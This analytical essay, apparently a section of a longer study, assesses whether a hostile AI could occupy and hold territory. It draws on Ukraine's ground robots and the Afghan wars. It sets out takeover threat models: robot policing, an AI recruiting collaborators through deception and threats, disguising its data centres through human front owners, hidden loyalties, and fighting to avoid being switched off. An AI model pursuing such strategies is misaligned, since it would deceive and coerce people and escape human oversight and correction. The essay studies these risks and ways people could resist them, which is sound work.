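Robots need no year at home between tours and can keep watch day and night, so fewer than 164 million might be enough. Existing stocks are far smaller, though there seems to be no reliable worldwide count of military robots. Ukraine probably uses more of them in combat than any other country, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes it as building ground robots by the tens of thousands. A Ukrainian translation of Axe's article gives the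 former defence minister's figure of 25,000 for the first half of 2026, with at least as many likely in the second half. If all 50,000 survived, they would provide 20 robots per 1,000 people in a country of 2.5 million, and the same ratio worldwide would require about 3,300 times as many.

Flying drones are far more common. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* puts Ukrainian production at around two million in 2024. Many were small attack drones that explode on their first successful flight, so they could kill people but not guard a checkpoint.

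Money might not be the main obstacle for an AI adversary. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 for a ground robot, so 164 million robots would cost $1.6 trillion to $4.9 trillion. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and an AI that controlled much of the world's industry could afford the robots.

Maintaining the robots would be harder. Ukraine's best-known robot sentry needed maintenance and a fresh charge every two days. At that rate, 164 million robots would need 82 million service visits a day. If each technician, human or robot, could make 20 visits a day, they would need about four million technicians. Cutting off an outpost would also work faster against robots that need charging every two days than against people. Afghan soldiers at Jaghatu in 2021 were still at their post after a week's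 siege, although they had run out of food and water.

These totals apply if people everywhere resist. At the American peacetime rate of 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people, the whole world would need only about 19 million officers. Most countries keep order at roughly that rate because most people accept their government. An AI that could keep existing police forces working for it would need far fewer robots, but it would then depend on the police.

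### What robots have taken and held in Ukraine

Uncrewed systems have taken ground in Ukraine, if the units' own accounts are right. TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots* gives the fullest description. In the summer of 2025, after infantry had twice failed to take a Russian position, the 3rd Assault Brigade sent four remote-controlled vehicles, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives. The first blew up the bunker's entrance. The second drove up and stopped, and the surviving soldiers wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering.

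President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that robots and drones had taken a position without infantry, and the brigade's statement suggests he meant this operation. Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine's latest battlefield move* reports that officials had not said where it took place or how long it lasted. The brigade called it the first capture of its kind, but *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes that claim as hard to corroborate.

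A remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun has also held ground, defending a road junction against repeated Russian attacks for 45 days in 2025, according to the Ukrainian corps that used it. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that the operator sat about 10 kilometres away. Drones overhead found targets for the vehicle.

Larger operations have had mixed results. The same corps says it retook 277 square kilometres between March and October 2026 in its Vivaldi offensive. Robots cleared mines and blew themselves up inside Russian fortifications, and heavy drones carried armed robots across the front line. The machines did much of the attacking, but that does not show they could have held the ground without soldiers.

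About two weeks after Vivaldi ended, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent 28 ground robots towards Russian lines, 20 with grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. Russian drones seem to have stopped them. Axe treats the attack as confirmed, but Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) is more cautious because the number of robots and the outcome come from Russian sources.

Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* also argues that drones cannot replace infantry. The 45-day defence, in which a robot kept soldiers away from a junction, is a small counterexample. But an occupation involves tasks the robot did not face, such as finding out which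 villager had buried a bomb or settling a quarrel over land.

Guard duty tied down many of the occupiers' soldiers. Machines could plausibly do much of that work, as well as the supply runs that Ukrainian robots already make. Those robots carried out more than 25,000 missions of all kinds in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

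An AI adversary could operate its robots itself, with as many copies as its computers could run, so it might not need the human operators that such machines rely on today. The Decoder cites a CSIS report that found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, meaning none that find, choose and attack targets by themselves. The AI's robots would still need a radio link or enough computing power on board. Software that steers a small attack drone over the last stretch, where the link often fails, already raises its hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But hitting a vehicle is much simpler than policing a village.

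### Will and loyalty

Machines do not vote, mourn their dead or desert to be with their families. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers who may refuse to shoot, officials who may resign and workers who may strike. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced all of them, he would no longer need their support. He would not have to automate the whole army to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

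The argument mainly concerns people using obedient AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, but it also fits an AI acting for itself. Seizing a government is the easy part, as it was in Kabul in 1979. To keep power without popular support, the new ruler would also need machines to do most of the country's work. An AI that needed human technicians would still be vulnerable to strikes.

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) makes a related argument about repression. Rulers extended the vote partly because they needed large numbers of citizens to fight their wars and pay for them. Automated weapons would reduce that need, and AI surveillance would make it easier to stop a revolt early, so rulers would have less reason to bargain. The paper reviews existing research and does not test this prediction. It also gives the counterargument that autonomous weapons could spread to groups outside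 government within two decades, which would make repression harder again. Ordinary guns might not be enough to resist it. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi.

An AI's will to fight could also be stronger than an occupier's. In Mack's theory, great powers give up small wars because their own survival is not in danger, whereas an AI's survival would be in danger if people were trying to switch it off.

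An AI might still decide that a poor, mountainous district with no industry was not worth 20 robots per 1,000 people, because the same robots and electricity could be useful elsewhere. People who lived there could encourage that decision by making the district harder to hold. An AI determined to prevent anyone from building a rival would be less able to leave such places alone, since it would have to keep some watch on every place with enough electricity and chips.

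Machines might also change sides. Forethought warns that someone with a large lead in hacking could take over many military robots at once, and that an AI's developers could give it hidden loyalties that are hard to detect. People fighting an AI might be able to use both methods against it. Afghan garrisons in 2021 surrendered as they heard about other surrenders, whereas identical machines with the same software flaw could all fail within minutes.

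Reliance on human collaborators would be the most familiar weakness. According to Cold Takes, AI systems would recruit people with deception, threats and promises of better treatment once the AI is in charge. Like Afghan officials and policemen, these people would have to choose whether to stay loyal or defect. The United States could not persuade Afghans that it would stay after it announced a withdrawal date, but an AI with no home country to return to could more easily persuade its collaborators. However, they would have less reason to believe that it would still reward them once robots could do their jobs. Anyone who expected to be replaced would have a good reason to defect early, while the AI still needed them.

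### Finding people

In the earlier surveillance example, most of the people the system flagged were not fighters. The table repeats the calculation with one-hundredth as many false matches, first for the same number of fighters and then for a much smaller group.

| | Original system | Improved system | Improved system, few fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters among 10 million adults | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
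| Others wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Fighters flagged | 47,500 | 47,500 | 475 |
| Other people flagged | 99,500 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 32% | 98% | 32% |

Against a large insurgency, an AI that made 995 mistakes instead of 99,500 would give far fewer families a reason to fight it. It would still miss 2,500 fighters, who could do a lot of damage to roads and power lines. The last column shows that when fighters are a hundred times rarer, the share of correct matches falls back to where it was, so most of the people flagged are innocent again. Having few fighters could therefore help protect a resistance that was just starting, like the Taliban in 2002.

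The calculation also leaves out everyone who has not yet decided to fight, such as a man who joins after the system has scanned him and soldiers have destroyed his house.

An AI might avoid the "information starvation" that Lyall and Wilson blame for the failures of mechanised armies. It could speak every local language, hold millions of conversations at once and remember which families had quarrelled over timber or land. American officers in the Korengal valley badly needed that knowledge. But the AI would still depend on people telling it the truth. Rivals like the businessman who had Haji Matin's house bombed could mislead it, and villagers who expected insurgents to punish informers would still keep quiet.

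### Hiding from a better searcher

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) is the most direct study of whether AI favours the side that searches or the side that hides. It divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

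ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a study whose researchers do not expect AI to make the battlefield transparent. The study proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that organise deception. These could move decoys around, send false radio traffic, time real movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and let the enemy see a few genuine units to add to the confusion. An AI searching for the real units would then face a huge number of possible targets, most of them false.

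The study also identifies a mathematical limit on combining reports from many sensors into one picture. The problem is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. Missing information is a firmer limit, because even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

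An article in *War on the Rocks* likewise argues that AI could help those who hide at least as much as those who look for them. It disputes a prediction in *Foreign Affairs* that new sensors will leave "nowhere to hide".

However, the RAND study is about rival states, each with its own AI and the money for decoys. People resisting an AI might have neither. The Taliban hid more cheaply, by living among people who looked and dressed like them. That worked because the Americans were unwilling to treat a whole village as the enemy. An AI that did not care whom it killed would have less need to tell fighters from farmers, though killing the farmers would deprive it of their work and give the survivors more reason to resist.

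The study's findings on quantity favour an AI that could build robots cheaply. In ScienceBlog's example, 300 fighter jets meet 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is nine times as deadly as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple combat model dating from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. But the model assumes that both sides can find and fire at each other, and insurgents survive by preventing that, so it is much more useful for explaining how an AI might defeat an army than how it might hold a country.

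The other two contests matter less directly. The RAND researchers expect commanders to keep leaving many decisions to local units, because those units know things that headquarters does not. An AI with copies in distant districts would probably do the same. AI could help cyber defenders by removing software flaws before release, but an AI used for defence would be a new target for hackers.

### Governing after the fighting

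The American-backed republic lost support partly because its police demanded bribes and its courts sold verdicts. An AI could put an honest judge in every district at little cost. That judge would have no relatives to favour and no need to recover the price of its post, and it could hear a land dispute as quickly as a Taliban judge. Von Knebel suggests that rulers who no longer need their citizens might still provide basic services to secure their position, as the Gulf monarchies do.

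Good services would probably reduce resistance, as village projects did in much of Afghanistan, but they might not make people accept a ruler they had not chosen and could not remove. Most Afghans who rebelled in 1841 or 1979 were not asking for better administration. The AI would also have to send people or machines to the village to enforce its verdicts. And judging land disputes honestly would not help if people disliked what the AI wanted from them.

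### Sanctuary and outside supply

If an AI controlled the whole world, its opponents would have no neighboring country to shelter in, as the Afghan insurgents had in Pakistan, and no foreign power to send them missiles. This could matter a great deal, since Connable and Libicki's data show that insurgents without a sanctuary seldom won.

But a few of them did win. Massoud's men could retreat into side valleys inside Afghanistan. Insurgents can also get weapons from their enemy, and the mujahideen armed themselves partly with deserters' rifles. People fighting an AI might capture its robots or buy parts from the workers who repair them.

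An AI would probably have to control part of the world before it controlled all of it. During that time, every government outside its control could shelter and supply its opponents. Those governments would have a stronger motive than Pakistan or the CIA had, because they might be conquered next. The AI could threaten them, as the Soviet Union threatened Pakistan, or offer them a deal, as Britain did with Abdur Rahman, and some might accept.

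One AI might arm people against a rival AI for the reasons that led Washington to arm the mujahideen, and might stop as abruptly once it had what it wanted. Cold Takes argues that people could not rely on competing AI systems to keep each other in check if the systems had aims different from ours and were willing to work together. That is correct if they cooperate, but it is far from obvious that they would, since human great powers have often disliked each other more than they disliked the rebels in each other's territories.

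### The AI's own supply line

Afghan insurgents could attack convoys on the Salang road or trucks from Karachi, but not the factories in the Urals or Ohio that made the occupiers' weapons. This was a large part of why the wars were "limited" for the occupiers. An AI would lack that protection if its power stations, chip plants and data centres stood among the people it was trying to control.

Large AI data centres cannot move and are hard to hide. The largest one operating in 2026 can draw close to a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It needs high-voltage lines, substations and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images. Cold Takes accepts that if everyone realised AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could greatly reduce the number of AIs by attacking the few areas that hold most of the servers.

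In that account, the AI would prepare protected sites beforehand. Human allies could rent the buildings and own the servers, so that each site looked like an ordinary business. Later the AI could build up enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack, as they do with some small but well-armed countries. This seems possible for a modest site, but much harder to imagine for a chip plant or a site that would have to draw a gigawatt of electricity without attracting questions.

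Fixed sites are easier to guard than the occupiers' supply lines were, because an army can defend a few hundred power stations and factories without patrolling every road in Afghanistan. People would also hesitate to destroy power stations that ran their own hospitals and water pumps. But much of the threat would come from people the AI had to let in, such as a technician who could damage a transformer without being stopped by a guard at the gate.

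### The limits side by side

Some of the entries below would change if their assumptions were wrong. "Reversed" means something that protected the occupiers would endanger the AI.

| Limit | For an AI adversary | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Too few troops | Weakened | It can build robots by the tens of millions, or existing police forces obey it |
| Supplying remote posts | Unchanged | Robots still need frequent charging and repairs |
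| A public that tires of the war | Removed | It answers to no voters, allies or human ruling group |
| A region that is not worth its cost | Unchanged | It has other uses for the same machines and electricity |
| Soldiers who desert | Weakened | Its machines share its aims and nobody else can take control of them |
| Collaborators who change sides | Unchanged | It still needs people for work that robots cannot do |
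| Finding insurgents | Weakened | It makes far fewer false matches, and its opponents have no comparable AI to help them hide |
| Corrupt local government | Weakened | It can run courts and services itself, and people will use them |
| Sanctuary and foreign patrons | Removed | It controls the whole world and has no rival AI; otherwise unchanged |
| A home base that insurgents cannot reach | Reversed | It still depends on large, visible sites among the people it is trying to control |
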